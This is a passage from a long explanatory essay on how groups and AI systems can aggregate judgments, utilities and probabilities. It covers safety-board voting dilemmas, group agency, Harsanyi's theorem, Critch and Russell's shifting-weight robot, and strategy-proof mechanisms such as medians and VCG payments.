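Now suppose Cleo cares only about whether the release goes ahead. If she honestly reports that the safeguards are insufficient, both premises pass and the board calls for a delay. If she reports that they are sufficient, that premise fails by two votes to one and she gets the release she wanted. Ben can do the same by denying the capability. Dietrich and List show in *Strategy-Proof Judgment Aggregation* (2007) that for members like these, voting against both premises is never worse than voting honestly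 and is sometimes better. If Ben and Cleo both do it, the release goes ahead, just as it would after a vote on the conclusion. But the board now officially finds that the model has no dangerous capability, although two of its three members think it does.

Members who care about getting the premises right have no such incentive. Whether real evaluators are like that is an empirical question, because people can believe a claim without wanting the panel to endorse it. Dietrich and List give the example of an oil-company owner who accepts that carbon dioxide emissions warm the planet, but whose taxes will rise if the group says so. An evaluator who owns shares in the company that built the model is in a similar position.

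Supporters of premise-based voting also appeal to Condorcet's jury theorem, according to which majorities of independent and fairly reliable judges tend to be right. But the advantage depends on the facts of the case. Suppose each evaluator has a 70 per cent chance of being right about each premise, independently of the others. If a delay is warranted, voting on the premises produces one 61 per cent of the time, and voting on the conclusion 49 per cent. If the safeguards are weak but the model is harmless, voting on the premises causes a needless delay 17 per cent of the time, and voting on the conclusion 11 per cent. A board that fears a dangerous release much more than a needless delay therefore has a reason to vote on the premises.

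With a conclusion-based procedure, the evaluators vote only on the delay and reject it by two to one. Nobody can gain by misreporting, because each evaluator has one vote on the only question the board decides. Some political theorists like that the evaluators' reasons remain private, since people who disagree about reasons can still act together. For a safety board this is a serious drawback, because the board can't tell the company what to fix and has no earlier findings to apply when a similar model arrives next month.

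The board could also vote on the questions in a fixed order and let earlier answers bind later ones. If it votes on both premises before the delay, the result is the same as in premise-based voting. If it votes on the capability and then on the delay, it accepts the capability and rejects the delay. The agreed rule then commits it to finding the safeguards sufficient, although Ada and Cleo think they are not. With these opinions, the board always overrules a majority on the last question, so whoever sets the order chooses which majority is overruled.

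Fixing the order in advance takes this power away from the chair, but members may still gain by misreporting. Suppose the order is capability, delay, safeguards. Ada expects to lose on the delay, and most wants the board to find the safeguards insufficient. If she denies the capability, the board rejects it by two votes to one. The agreed rule then excludes a delay regardless of the safeguards, so the board can vote freely on them, and it finds them insufficient. This puts Ada's warning on record, but only because she concealed the danger that made it important. Letting the members choose the order doesn't help her either. If they care only about the release, Ben and Cleo will vote to put the delay ahead of at least one premise.

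The last option in the table is to leave questions undecided. If this board requires unanimity, it accepts only the agreed rule, but larger boards can use a lower threshold. With k connected propositions, requiring more than (k − 1)/k of the votes to accept each one prevents inconsistency. Here k is three, so a board of nine needs seven votes. As with cycles, an inconsistent result would require some member to accept the whole inconsistent set. Members gain nothing by misreporting their views, because the board decides each proposition only by the votes on it, and an extra vote in favor never hurts its chances.

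Even with a high quota, the board can accept two premises but not the conclusion that follows from them. If seven of the nine members affirm the capability and seven affirm that the safeguards are insufficient, as few as five may affirm both, so the delay can fall short of the quota. If the board then adds the delay by inference, a member who opposes it can again gain by voting against a premise that he believes.

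Dietrich and List proved that this trade-off is general. For questions connected like these, suppose a rule works for every combination of complete and consistent opinions, always returns complete and consistent judgments, and can accept or reject each proposition. If it also gives nobody an opportunity to gain by misreporting, it is a dictatorship.

Majority voting produces consistent judgments when opinions have the right structure, as it does with single-peaked preferences. List (2002) called this structure unidimensional alignment in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*. The members must fit on a line so that, for every proposition, those who accept it all stand to one side of those who reject it. If the number of members is odd, the majority agrees with the middle member on every question, so its views are consistent. Ada, Ben and Cleo don't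 fit on such a line, because whoever stands in the middle disagrees with both neighbours on some question. If further tests convinced Cleo that the safeguards were adequate, the three could line up in the order Ada, Ben, Cleo, and the board would adopt Ben's views. But the tests could equally leave them disagreeing as much as before.

### Does the board have a mind of its own?

Most bodies don't decide all their questions at once. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending. When it asks in September whether to cut spending elsewhere, its earlier votes bear on the answer. The evaluators would face the same difficulty if they ruled on the capability in January, the safeguards in June and the release in September. Their first two findings would commit the board to a delay that Ben and Cleo oppose. Reversing the June finding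 would overrule Ada and Cleo, who still think the safeguards insufficient, and reversing the January finding would overrule Ada and Ben. Unless somebody changes their mind, every complete and consistent set of views contradicts the majority on at least one question.

Pettit infers that a group which keeps its judgments consistent over time is an agent distinct from its members, because it must sometimes hold and act on a view that most of them reject. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021) gives three conditions for agency: an agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and the capacity to act on both. These conditions don't require consciousness. On this account, the members' opinions taken together still determine the group's views, but knowing the members' views on one question isn't enough to work out the group's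 view on it.

A sceptic can reply that this is all shorthand. On the simplest version, which List discusses, "Microsoft intends to increase profits" means that its managers, directors or shareholders intend it. The discursive dilemma makes that version hard to defend, since the board can call for a delay that most of its members oppose, and the workers can buy a guard that none of them wants to pay for. It doesn't rule out a more careful version, on which "The board has decided on a delay" could mean that three people voted in certain ways under rules they had agreed to treat as binding. This refers only to individuals and their rules, and it can be true even if nobody favours the delay. An outcome that nobody wanted also doesn't prove that an agent produced it, since drivers can cause a traffic jam that none of them wants without forming a group agent.

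List argues that a group can be an agent. If its behaviour makes sense only when we ascribe beliefs and goals to it, he argues, we have a provisional reason to think that it really has them, much as we have for believing in gravity. Economists, for example, explain what firms do by treating them as profit-maximisers, and scholars of international relations model the Cold War as a game between two states. The argument doesn't apply to every collective. When villagers cooperate to provide a public good, the agents are still the individual villagers.

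The disagreement is about whether explaining a group's behaviour requires attributing beliefs to the group, or whether doing so is merely convenient. It is hardly necessary for three evaluators who publish their votes, because the votes and the agreed rule fully explain the decision. The case is stronger for a ministry that has replaced most of its staff since it adopted a policy. Knowing only what the present staff think would be a poor basis for predicting the ministry's behaviour, though someone who also knew its rules and had read its files might predict it well enough. Other writers start from the individuals. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) contrasts List and Pettit's theory with an account of how individuals synchronise their intentions, based on the work of the developmental psychologist Michael Tomasello.

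### Representation and responsibility

If the board is an agent, it can represent the evaluators without agreeing with most of them on every question. It represents them if its views as a whole depend on the views of all three, so Ben can say without contradiction that the board favours a delay and he does not. But the board is then a separate party with its own record to protect, and the members must monitor it. If talk of the board is only shorthand, there is no separate party, and a delay that Ben and Cleo oppose binds them only because they accepted the procedure. The case for overruling them is then only as good as their reasons for accepting it.

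The two views also assign blame differently. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the legal proceedings held no one responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List (2019) argues in *Group Responsibility* that some organised groups can bear responsibility themselves, and that this responsibility is more than the sum of their members' shares. List adds that people who carry out, authorise or design a group's actions still answer for their own part, so directors can't escape blame by pointing to the company. Those who regard group agency as shorthand have to divide all the blame among such people, or accept that for some harms part of it goes unassigned.

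List suggests that a group agent is a special case of artificial intelligence, with people in place of electronic hardware. A company and an AI system both combine information from different sources, and both must keep the resulting views consistent to function well. But a group is made up of people whose attitudes together determine the group's attitudes, whereas the designers and operators of an AI system only influence it causally. So if the three evaluators handed their decision to an AI system, its verdict need not depend on their views unless somebody designed it to. Testing whether it did would be a separate task from testing whether its verdicts were consistent.

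List argues that regulators should allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if it has been engineered to act as a moral agent or someone has taken on liability for the harm it does. A reply to him, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, argues that requiring moral AI is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. It adds that transferring liability to a group can plausibly close the gap in responsibility only if there are independent grounds for holding that group responsible.

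## Combining goals and probabilities

A yes-or-no vote leaves out how sure an evaluator is and how much she thinks is at stake. Ada votes the same way whether she is 55 or 99 per cent sure that the model has a dangerous capability. The standard theory of rational choice uses both kinds of information. For each option, a unit multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The total is the option's expected utility, and a rational unit chooses the option with the highest total. An authority could choose the same way, but it would have to get its utilities and probabilities from its units.

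### Harsanyi's theorem

The problem is easiest when the units agree on the probabilities. The economist Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered lotteries, which are options that lead to each outcome with a known probability. Suppose that every unit ranks lotteries by expected utility, that the authority does the same, and that the Pareto condition holds for lotteries. Then, apart from a constant that makes no difference to any choice, the authority's utility for an outcome x is a weighted sum of the units' utilities:

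U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)

Greaves's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* states the theorem with a slightly stronger Pareto condition, under which the authority must also follow a single unit's preference if all the others are indifferent. This allows every weight to be positive. Under the ordinary condition some weights could be zero, so an authority that gave weight to only one unit would still satisfy it.

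We can see why the theorem holds by describing each lottery with the list of expected utilities it gives the units. If two lotteries have the same list, every unit is indifferent between them, so the authority must be too. The authority's expected utility therefore depends only on the list. If a coin toss decides between two lotteries, each unit's expected utility is the average of its expected utilities for the two lotteries, and the same holds for the authority. A function that preserves averages in this way has to be a weighted sum plus a constant, and the Pareto condition rules out negative weights.

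An example shows what goes wrong with other formulas.

| Option | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss between A and B (expected) | 5 | 5 |

If an authority judges every outcome by how well the worse-off unit does, it values C at 4 and the coin toss at 0, because one unit gets nothing however the coin lands. It therefore chooses C, although both units prefer the coin toss.

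The online essay *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* argues from this that an AI designed to serve all of humanity may make a choice that everyone rejects if its designers add a term for equality to its utility function. The essay also claims that equality is good only because people dislike risk, a dislike that their own utilities already reflect. But the theorem doesn't show this. As Greaves notes, someone who values equality for its own sake has a principled reason to reject the Pareto condition for lotteries, and could defend C on that ground.

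Harsanyi's theorem also doesn't determine the weights, so it doesn't solve the nine developers' problem of comparing one bloc's scores with another's. It covers only one set of preferences at a time, whereas Arrow's rules had to work for every set of preferences.

Harsanyi thought he had found an argument for utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that a number inferred from choices among lotteries need not measure well-being. Greaves replies that before decision theory, words like "well-being" probably didn't refer to any precise quantity, so Harsanyi couldn't have confused such a quantity with the one inferred from choices. This dispute matters more to moral philosophers than to a standards body, because a body that acts for companies has to work with what they would choose, whether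 or not it is good for them.

### Fairness and the cake

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the assumption that the authority itself should maximise expected utility. Suppose the building with three flats has one free parking space, and two of the owners want it equally. Whoever gets the space has a utility of 1 and the other has 0. With equal weights, the expected total is 1 whether the board gives the space to the first owner, gives it to the second or tosses a coin, so the board is indifferent among the three. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives both owners a chance. But nobody who maximises expected utility can prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results, since the value of the toss is their average.

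A board that did prefer the toss would face a problem after the coin landed. Suppose the first owner wins. Handing her the space is now the same as giving it to her outright, which the board likes less than tossing a coin, so it should toss again. Diamond's supporters can reply that the board should remember the first toss, since a fair procedure still counts after it is over.

Harsanyi's supporters can accept this by describing the outcomes more fully, so that losing after a fair toss is a different outcome from losing without ever having had a chance. If the owners care about the difference, their utilities reflect it and the weighted sum favours the toss. This keeps the formula but makes it less informative, because a board can defend almost any choice by including enough of the procedure in its description of the outcome. It also makes fairness matter only if the owners care about it.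 Someone who agrees with Diamond may think the board should toss a coin even if neither owner cares.

The earlier table shows a similar difficulty. An authority could favour the unit with the lower expected utility, rather than the one that ends up with less. It would then choose the coin toss over C, by 5 to 4, as both units want. But if the coin selected A, unit 2 would have nothing and the authority would want to switch to C. So in this case an authority that cares about equality either overrules both units before the toss or wants to overturn the result afterwards. An authority that maximises the equally weighted sum does neither, but it is indifferent between A and B and has no objection to giving one unit everything.

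In 2025 the AI researcher Richard Ngo gave a version of the problem in which two agents merge. Alice and Bob each value cake linearly, so twice as much cake is twice as good. The merged agent's utility is a weighted average of theirs. If Alice's weight is w and she gets a share s of a cake while Bob gets the rest, the merged agent's utility is ws + (1 − w)(1 − s). This is highest when Alice gets the whole cake if w is above one half, and when Bob gets it if w is below one half. At exactly one half, every division is equally good, so the slightest inducement could make the merged agent give the whole cake to either of them. Alice and Bob might want it to value fairness between them, but no weighted average of their utilities includes fairness. They could toss a coin to decide whom it should favour, but the loser would have a reason to back out.

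One reply is that agents with linear utilities have little reason to object. Alice values an even chance of a whole cake exactly as much as half a cake. She may even do better with an indifferent merged agent if it gives each cake to whichever of them is cheaper to supply and she is as likely as Bob to be the cheaper one. The merged agent would then produce more cake for the same money, so both could expect more than they would get separately.

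The extreme divisions also depend on the linear utilities. If Alice and Bob each value cake at the square root of the amount, equal weights produce an even split, and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give Alice about 69 per cent. Most people value cake in a way closer to this, though a company may value revenue almost linearly.

A more general argument assumes that Alice and Bob can toss coins to choose between plans. Any plan that cannot be improved for one without hurting the other then maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. If they merge in a way that does not maximise such a sum, they pass up a plan that would be better for at least one of them and worse for neither.

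Ngo answered that these replies assume an idealised bargain. Each agent has a reason to misstate its costs, and one that learns it will get no more cake has a reason to defect. An ally of Alice could also sell the merged agent cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them, which would divert Bob's resources to her. These objections are consistent with Harsanyi's theorem, because he took the units' utilities as known and did not ask whether the units would consent to merge. An authority could therefore satisfy the theorem and still break up.

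### When the units disagree about the facts

In *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), Alice and Bob have another cake, and this time they disagree about its colour. They own a robot that will divide the cake, which neither they nor the robot has seen yet. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it is green. Neither cares about the colour, and each knows what the other believes.

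If they tell the robot to split the cake, each gets 20. They could instead bet on the cake's color, with Alice getting the whole cake if it is red and Bob getting it if it is green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the bet.

Suppose the robot averages their probabilities and adds up their utilities. It then treats red and green as equally likely, values the split at 40 in total and the bet at 30, and splits the cake even though both owners prefer the bet. Changing its probabilities for the colours wouldn't help, because with equal weights on the owners' utilities the bet is worth 30 whatever the cake's colour. The robot would prefer the bet if it gave much more weight to one owner's utility and also leaned heavily towards that owner's belief about the colour. For instance, with a 90 per cent weight on Alice's utility and a 90 per cent belief in red, the bet is worth 24.6 and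 the split 20.

The economists Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved in 1979 that this is a general difficulty. They considered authorities that use one procedure to combine the units' probabilities and a separate one to combine their utilities. Unless a single unit dictates, no such authority can guarantee Pareto-optimal choices, meaning choices that cannot be improved for one unit without making another worse off. Philippe Mongin showed in 1995 that the difficulty arises even without separate procedures. If the units' probabilities and utilities differ enough, an authority with one probability for each event and one utility for each outcome can satisfy the Pareto condition only by taking both from the same unit. Even that fails under the stronger condition in Greaves's statement, which would require the authority to side with the other units whenever its chosen unit was indifferent.

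Harsanyi's result therefore depends on shared probabilities, which most groups don't have. But perhaps the authority should not respect the units' agreement in cases like the bet, where Alice and Bob want the same thing for incompatible reasons. Economists call this spurious unanimity. The same numbers could apply to two AI companies, each 90 per cent sure of winning a race that is worth 30 to the winner and nothing to the loser. A common limit on the pace would be worth 20 to each. Both companies would vote for the race, although their chances of winning cannot total more than 100 per cent.

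Greaves reports an argument by Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that supports overruling them: individuals are sovereign in matters of taste, but their beliefs about the facts do not deserve the same deference. In 2004 Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed applying the Pareto condition only where the units agree on the relevant probabilities. The authority's utility is then a weighted sum of the units' utilities, and its probability for each event is a weighted average of theirs. Such an authority could split the cake and impose the limit. Other economists let the authority hold several probabilities at once. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) discusses rules under which each of the authority's probabilities must be a weighted average of some of the units' probabilities.

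In the race, the case for overruling the companies is strong. The authority can be certain that at least one company is overconfident, even if it cannot tell which, and the race reduces their combined utility from 40 to 30 whoever wins. But each company sincerely expects the authority's decision to make it worse off, and may leave because of it. The weaker Pareto condition could also let an authority dismiss almost any unanimous wish as a product of conflicting beliefs, since units that disagree about one important probability usually disagree about many.

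### Weights that follow the forecasts

One can also keep the Pareto condition in full and drop the assumption that the authority has a single opinion about the facts. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) works out what this requires, and Critch's paper with Russell presents the result more simply. Critch had in mind two nations that might share a powerful AI system but would build competing ones if they could not agree on how the shared one should behave.

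The founders are the units that set up the authority. Before the robot sees the cake, each founder can evaluate a policy, which is a complete plan for what the robot will do after every possible observation. The founders can mix policies by tossing a coin at the start. As with Ngo's agents, any Pareto-optimal policy then maximises a fixed weighted sum of the founders' expected utilities, each calculated using that founder's own probabilities.

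Each founder's expected utility is itself a sum with one term for every possible observation, and each term includes the probability which that founder gave to the observation. Once the robot has observed o, only the terms for o matter. Its best action is the one that maximises

w₁ · P₁(o) · E₁[u₁ | o] + w₂ · P₂(o) · E₂[u₂ | o]

Here w₁ is the first founder's initial weight, P₁(o) is the probability the founder gave to o, and E₁[u₁ | o] is the utility the founder would expect from the action after observing o. The second founder's term has the same form. A founder's weight at any time is therefore its initial weight multiplied by the probability it gave to what the robot had observed by then.

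Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, splitting it scores 20 and giving it to Bob scores 3, so the robot gives it to Alice. If the cake is green, Bob gets it, so the robot carries out the bet that both founders wanted.

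No robot with fixed weights can give each founder an expected utility of 27. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot splits the cake whatever its colour. If her weight is higher, she always gets the whole cake, and if it is lower, Bob does. At exactly one third or two thirds, two of these options tie, and Critch and Russell show that no way of breaking the ties gives both founders 27.

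The weights also depend on how much the founders' forecasts differ. With forecasts of 60 and 40 per cent, a red cake would move the weights only to 3 to 2, and the robot would still split the cake. Over several independent events, the shifts multiply. If the founders give forecasts of 90 and 10 per cent for each of three such events and all three happen, the weights become 9 to 1, then 81 to 1, then 729 to 1.

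The calculation looks like Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, but here the evidence changes how much each founder's goals count. The robot keeps using Bob's beliefs to judge what is good for Bob, however inaccurate Bob's predictions have been. It avoids Mongin's result because it has no single probability for red that applies to both founders. Its choices are still coherent. Critch and Russell show that it acts like an agent that doesn't know whether the world is as Alice or Bob describes it, and that cares about Alice's utility in the first case and Bob's in the second. If the founders have the same beliefs, every observation multiplies their weights by the same number, so the ratio stays fixed and the method reduces to Harsanyi's formula.

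The result assumes that each founder knows what the other believed at the start and has already taken it into account. Bob must know that Alice is 90 per cent sure of red and still be 90 per cent sure of green. In practice, a founder that learned the other was so confident would often revise its own opinion, and the two would have less to bet on.

### Would the loser still call it its own?

Suppose the cake was red and Alice has eaten it. Bob agreed to the plan, which he thought had only a 10 per cent chance of ending this way. He would have turned down an offer to split the cake, so in that sense the robot did exactly what he wanted.

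But the robot keeps the new weights. When the next cake arrives and nobody disagrees about its colour, Bob's utility has a weight of only one tenth, so Alice gets the whole cake again. The robot's decisions still depend arithmetically on Bob's utility, so it passes a formal test of representation. But Bob could reasonably call it Alice's robot, because it divides every such cake as she would.

Critch and Russell suggest that contracts which settle bets of this kind could make negotiations more successful, "provided the principals remained willing to uphold the contract" afterwards. Their model leaves out founders who go on acting after they have built the robot, which they name as a separate technical challenge. This is a large omission for a coordinating authority, since its units by definition keep the power to act. The theorem identifies a plan that both founders would choose in advance,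 but they might not both keep to it later.

The founders could protect themselves by agreeing that neither weight may fall below 40 per cent. In the cake example, the robot would then always split the cake, and each founder would expect 20 at the outset instead of 27. Each would give up 7 so that the robot continued to take both founders' goals into account. Whether they should accept this depends on how much an authority loses when a founder stops cooperating, which the cake example doesn't measure.

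Suppose two companies set up a standards body, and one forecasts a 90 per cent chance of a serious AI incident in the first year while the other forecasts 10 per cent. If the incident happens, the formula gives the first company's goals nine times the weight of the second's. The first company's better forecast is a good reason to trust it more when the body next estimates a risk, but not to help it sell its own products, which is one of its goals. The body could instead revise only its trust in the companies' forecasts and keep the weights on their goals fixed. At the outset, both companies would expect to gain less from this than from betting on their forecasts by letting the weights change, but the body would be easier to defend after the incident.

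### Agents as probability distributions

Critch treats what a founder wants separately from what it expects. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) combine the two in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* and ask when joining a group makes every member better off. They model an agent as a probability distribution over a finite set of outcomes. Its welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome, so an agent is better off when something it considers likely happens.

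Lee and colleagues make this choice for two reasons. First, in active inference, a theory from neuroscience, an agent acts to make its own predictions come true, so its predictions also express its goals. Second, developers train language models to assign high log-probability to their training text. The paper is mainly about a single model that one can view as a composite of several such agents, but the theorems apply to any members that fit the description.

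The members' distributions can be combined in two standard ways, with weights βᵢ that add up to 1:

Linear pool: P(o) = β₁P₁(o) + … + βₙPₙ(o)

Logarithmic pool: P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ ÷ Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Linear pooling amounts to choosing a member at random, with chances equal to the weights, and letting it decide. In a logarithmic pool, any member can veto an outcome by giving it a probability of zero. If one treats log-probabilities as utilities, the logarithmic pool also follows Harsanyi's formula, because its log-probability is a weighted sum of the members' log-probabilities plus a constant.

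Member i gains from joining if its expected welfare is higher under the pool than under its own distribution, that is, if

Δᵢ = Σ P(o) log Pᵢ(o) − Σ Pᵢ(o) log Pᵢ(o)

is positive, where each sum runs over all the outcomes.

When two members with different beliefs about two possible outcomes form a logarithmic pool, if one gains, the other loses. If member i gives the first outcome a probability xᵢ and the pool gives it x, then member i's gain is Δᵢ = (x − xᵢ) log(xᵢ ÷ (1 − xᵢ)). The pool's probability always lies between the two members' probabilities. If both members think the first outcome more likely than not, the more confident one loses and the other gains. For example, with beliefs of 0.9 and 0.6 and equal weights, the pool's probability is about 0.79, so the first member loses 0.25 and the second gains 0.08, using natural logarithms. If the members' probabilities are on opposite sides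 of one half, both lose.

Lee and colleagues prove that, with three or more outcomes, every member gains from a logarithmic pool for some distributions. In their construction, the members share a favourite outcome but have different minor ones. The table compares two pairs of members with equal weights. In each pair, the members differ only in which of the first two outcomes they consider more likely, so pooling affects both equally.

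| | Members that largely agree | Members that disagree more |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | (0.07, 0.03, 0.90) | (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) |
| Member 2 | (0.03, 0.07, 0.90) | (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) |
| Logarithmic pool | (0.046, 0.046, 0.908) | (0.183, 0.183, 0.634) |
| Change in each member's welfare | +0.006 | −0.068 |
| Linear pool | (0.05, 0.05, 0.90) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) |
| Change in each member's welfare | −0.017 | −0.110 |

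In each pair, logarithmic pooling moves some of member 1's probability from the first outcome to the third, which both members consider the most likely, and some to the second, which member 1 considers the least likely. In the pair that largely agrees, member 1 gains about 0.019 from the shift to the third outcome and loses about 0.014 from the shift to the second. In the other pair, member 1 gains about 0.024 and loses about 0.091, so pooling leaves both members worse off.

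Under linear pooling, no member can gain unless another loses, however many outcomes there are. A linear pool of different distributions is more spread out than its members are on average, and spreading probability more widely lowers welfare by this measure. Random choice between the members therefore does worse here than in Ngo's example, where an even chance of the whole cake was worth as much to Alice as half of it.

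Lee and colleagues prove that some groups are incompatible, meaning that even with logarithmic pooling, at least one member loses under any choice of positive weights. They also show that a composite member can gain from joining while one of its own parts loses. Similarly, a company can benefit from a common standard while one of its departments does not.

All of these results except the definitions of the two pools depend on measuring welfare by log-probability. There are good reasons to doubt that measure, since people often expect what they don't want. For example, an evaluator who is 90 per cent sure that a model will cause an accident would, on this measure, be better off if the accident happened.

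The impossibility for two outcomes disappears if welfare can differ from expectation. Lee and colleagues show this with a general construction before adopting the logarithm. In its simplest case, Alice is 90 per cent sure of the first outcome but wants the second, and Bob is 90 per cent sure of the second but wants the first. With equal weights, the pool gives each outcome 50 per cent. If the pool determines what happens, both gain, because each now has a 50 per cent chance of getting the outcome they want instead of 10 per cent.

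Comparing the pool with a member's own distribution is also a strange test of whether that member should join. The distribution that maximises an agent's expected log-probability puts all the probability on the outcome the agent considers most likely. In the pair that largely agrees, each member would gain about 0.281 if the third outcome were certain, roughly fifty times what it gains by pooling. Either could pursue this gain without the other by becoming more decisive. The training of language models doesn't settle the matter, because training adjusts the model's probabilities to fit a fixed text, whereas here the agent's probabilities stay fixed and the pool changes how often each outcome occurs.

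The measure is more plausible for a language model's next word than for a company or a state, because a model's distribution over words determines what it writes. Lee and colleagues present the analysis as a theoretical baseline and don't claim that the component agents correspond to identifiable parts of any real model. If units can report their goals separately from their forecasts, an authority would lose information by treating the two as one.

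## Honest reports and the transfer of power

Harsanyi's formula and Critch's shifting weights both depend on the units' true preferences, which an authority can usually learn only by asking. A unit that knows how the authority will use its answer may gain by lying. Even with honest answers, the authority can't act on them until the units give it some of their power, and they have to believe that it will keep to their agreement.

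### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Suppose the seven members of a standards body are choosing between no limit on the pace of AI development (N), a voluntary limit (V) and a legal one (L). They use the Borda count, with two points for a first place and one for a second. Three members rank N, V, L and four rank V, N, L.

| Ballots | N | V | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 10 | 11 | 0 |
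| The three report N, L, V | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| The four respond with V, L, N | 6 | 8 | 7 |

With honest ballots, V wins by one point. If the three members who favour N pretend to like V least, N wins by 10 to 8. One of them acting alone could have forced a tie at 10. If the other four respond by pretending to like N least, V wins again, but only by one point over L, which all seven members actually rank last.

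Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson conjectured in 1961 that this weakness was general, and Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently in 1973 and 1975. Their theorem applies to any rule that selects one option for every list of rankings, without using chance, and allows at least three options to win. If such a rule is strategy-proof, it is a dictatorship, in which one unit always gets its favourite among the options that can win.

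The original proofs relied on Arrow's theorem. A later proof by Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg is more direct, and it is short when there are two units and three options. Once unit 1 has reported, unit 2's menu is the set of options that unit 2 can still bring about. Under a strategy-proof rule, unit 2 always gets its favourite option from the menu, because otherwise it would gain by submitting a report that produces that option.

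Unit 1's favourite option, say N, is always on the menu. Some pair of reports makes N win, so if unit 2 gives its report from that pair, unit 1 can get N, and a strategy-proof rule must give it N when it reports honestly. An option that both units rank first therefore always wins. The rest of unit 1's ranking doesn't affect the menu. If it did, there would be two reports that both rank N first, with some option L on the menu for the first report but not the second. When unit 2 ranks L first and N second, the first report would make L win and the second would make N win. If the first report were unit 1's honest one, it would gain by giving the second instead.

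The menu can't contain just N and V. Suppose it did when unit 1 ranks N, L, V and unit 2 ranks L, V, N. Unit 2 can't get L, so V wins, which is unit 1's last choice. Unit 1 would have done better by falsely putting L first, because L wins when both units favour it. The menu therefore holds either unit 1's favourite alone or all three options. Which of these it holds can't depend on what unit 1's favourite is. If reporting N left unit 2 only N but reporting V left it all three options, a unit 1 that ranks V, N, L would falsely report N whenever unit 2 favoured L, to keep L from winning. So either the menu always holds only unit 1's favourite, which makes unit 1 a dictator, or it always holds all three options, which makes unit 2 a dictator. An induction extends the proof to any number of units.

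Gibbard's own theorem is wider, covering any procedure without chance in which each unit picks from a set of actions, such as giving scores or grades. If three or more outcomes are possible and no unit is a dictator, some unit will have preferences for which no single action is best whatever the others do. Suppose members may tick as many options as they like, and the option with the most ticks wins. A member who ranks N first, V second and L third should tick V as well as N if the real contest is between V and L, but not if it is between N and V. Collecting more detailed ballots therefore doesn't ensure honest reports.

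Neither theorem shows how often anyone will gain by misreporting. The three members who buried V needed a fair idea of how the other four would vote, and in a large electorate few voters know that much or have enough influence to change the result. The risk is greater in a standards body, which has few members, and they have usually argued with one another for years and may be able to predict each other's votes.

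### Medians, payments and lotteries

If only two options can win, majority voting is strategy-proof, but someone has to choose those two. With more options, an authority can still get honest reports if it knows something about the shape of the members' preferences.

Suppose three companies must agree on how many large training runs each may start in a year, and their ideal limits are 2, 4 and 9. If they report these honestly, the mean is 5. If the third company reports 15 instead of 9, the mean rises to 7, and reporting 21 would raise it to 9. The first company can lower the mean slightly by reporting zero. The reports are then poor evidence of what the companies want.

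The median is 4, and the third company can't raise it by exaggerating. It can change the result only by reporting a number below 4, which moves the limit further from its ideal. Likewise, the first company can change the result only by reporting a number above 4, which moves the limit further from its own ideal. The second company already has the limit it wants. This argument depends on single-peaked preferences. If the third company likes 9 best but prefers 2 to 4, perhaps because it expects such a strict limit to collapse within months, it can report 2 and make that the median.

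The companies might also have to set the maximum size of a run. They could take the median on each question separately, and honesty would remain the best policy as long as no company's ideal size depended on the number of runs. But a company that is allowed only two runs will probably want bigger ones. Kim Border and James Jordan studied voting on several quantities at once and found that with even a very slight dependence of this kind, dictatorship is again the only rule under which honesty is always the best policy, at least among rules that adopt whatever limits all the members agree are ideal.

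Payments work for a much wider range of preferences. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism charges each unit for the loss its report imposes on the others. In the earlier example, three flat owners scored the roof, the lift and the boiler; here, each point is worth a thousand dollars. The board chooses the boiler, which has the highest total. To find each owner's payment, it works out what the other two would have got if that owner had not taken part.

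| Owner | Best total for the other two | Their total with the boiler | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top floor | 19 (boiler) | 19 | 0 |
| Middle floor | 12 (roof) | 11 | 1 |
| Ground floor | 14 (lift) | 10 | 4 |

Under the simple sum, the top-floor owner could get the lift by scoring it 10 instead of 4. She still can, but now she has to pay 8, because the other two lose 8 when the lift replaces the boiler. The change is worth only 3 to her. In general, if the board chooses option x, owner i ends up with

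vᵢ(x) + (the others' reported total for x) − hᵢ

where vᵢ(x) is what x is really worth to her and hᵢ is the best total the others could have had without her. She can't influence hᵢ. She therefore wants the board to maximise her true value plus the others' reported values, and it does exactly that if she reports the truth. Gibbard's theorem doesn't apply because the board already knows part of what each owner wants, namely to keep her money, and knows that a dollar is worth the same to her whichever job it chooses.

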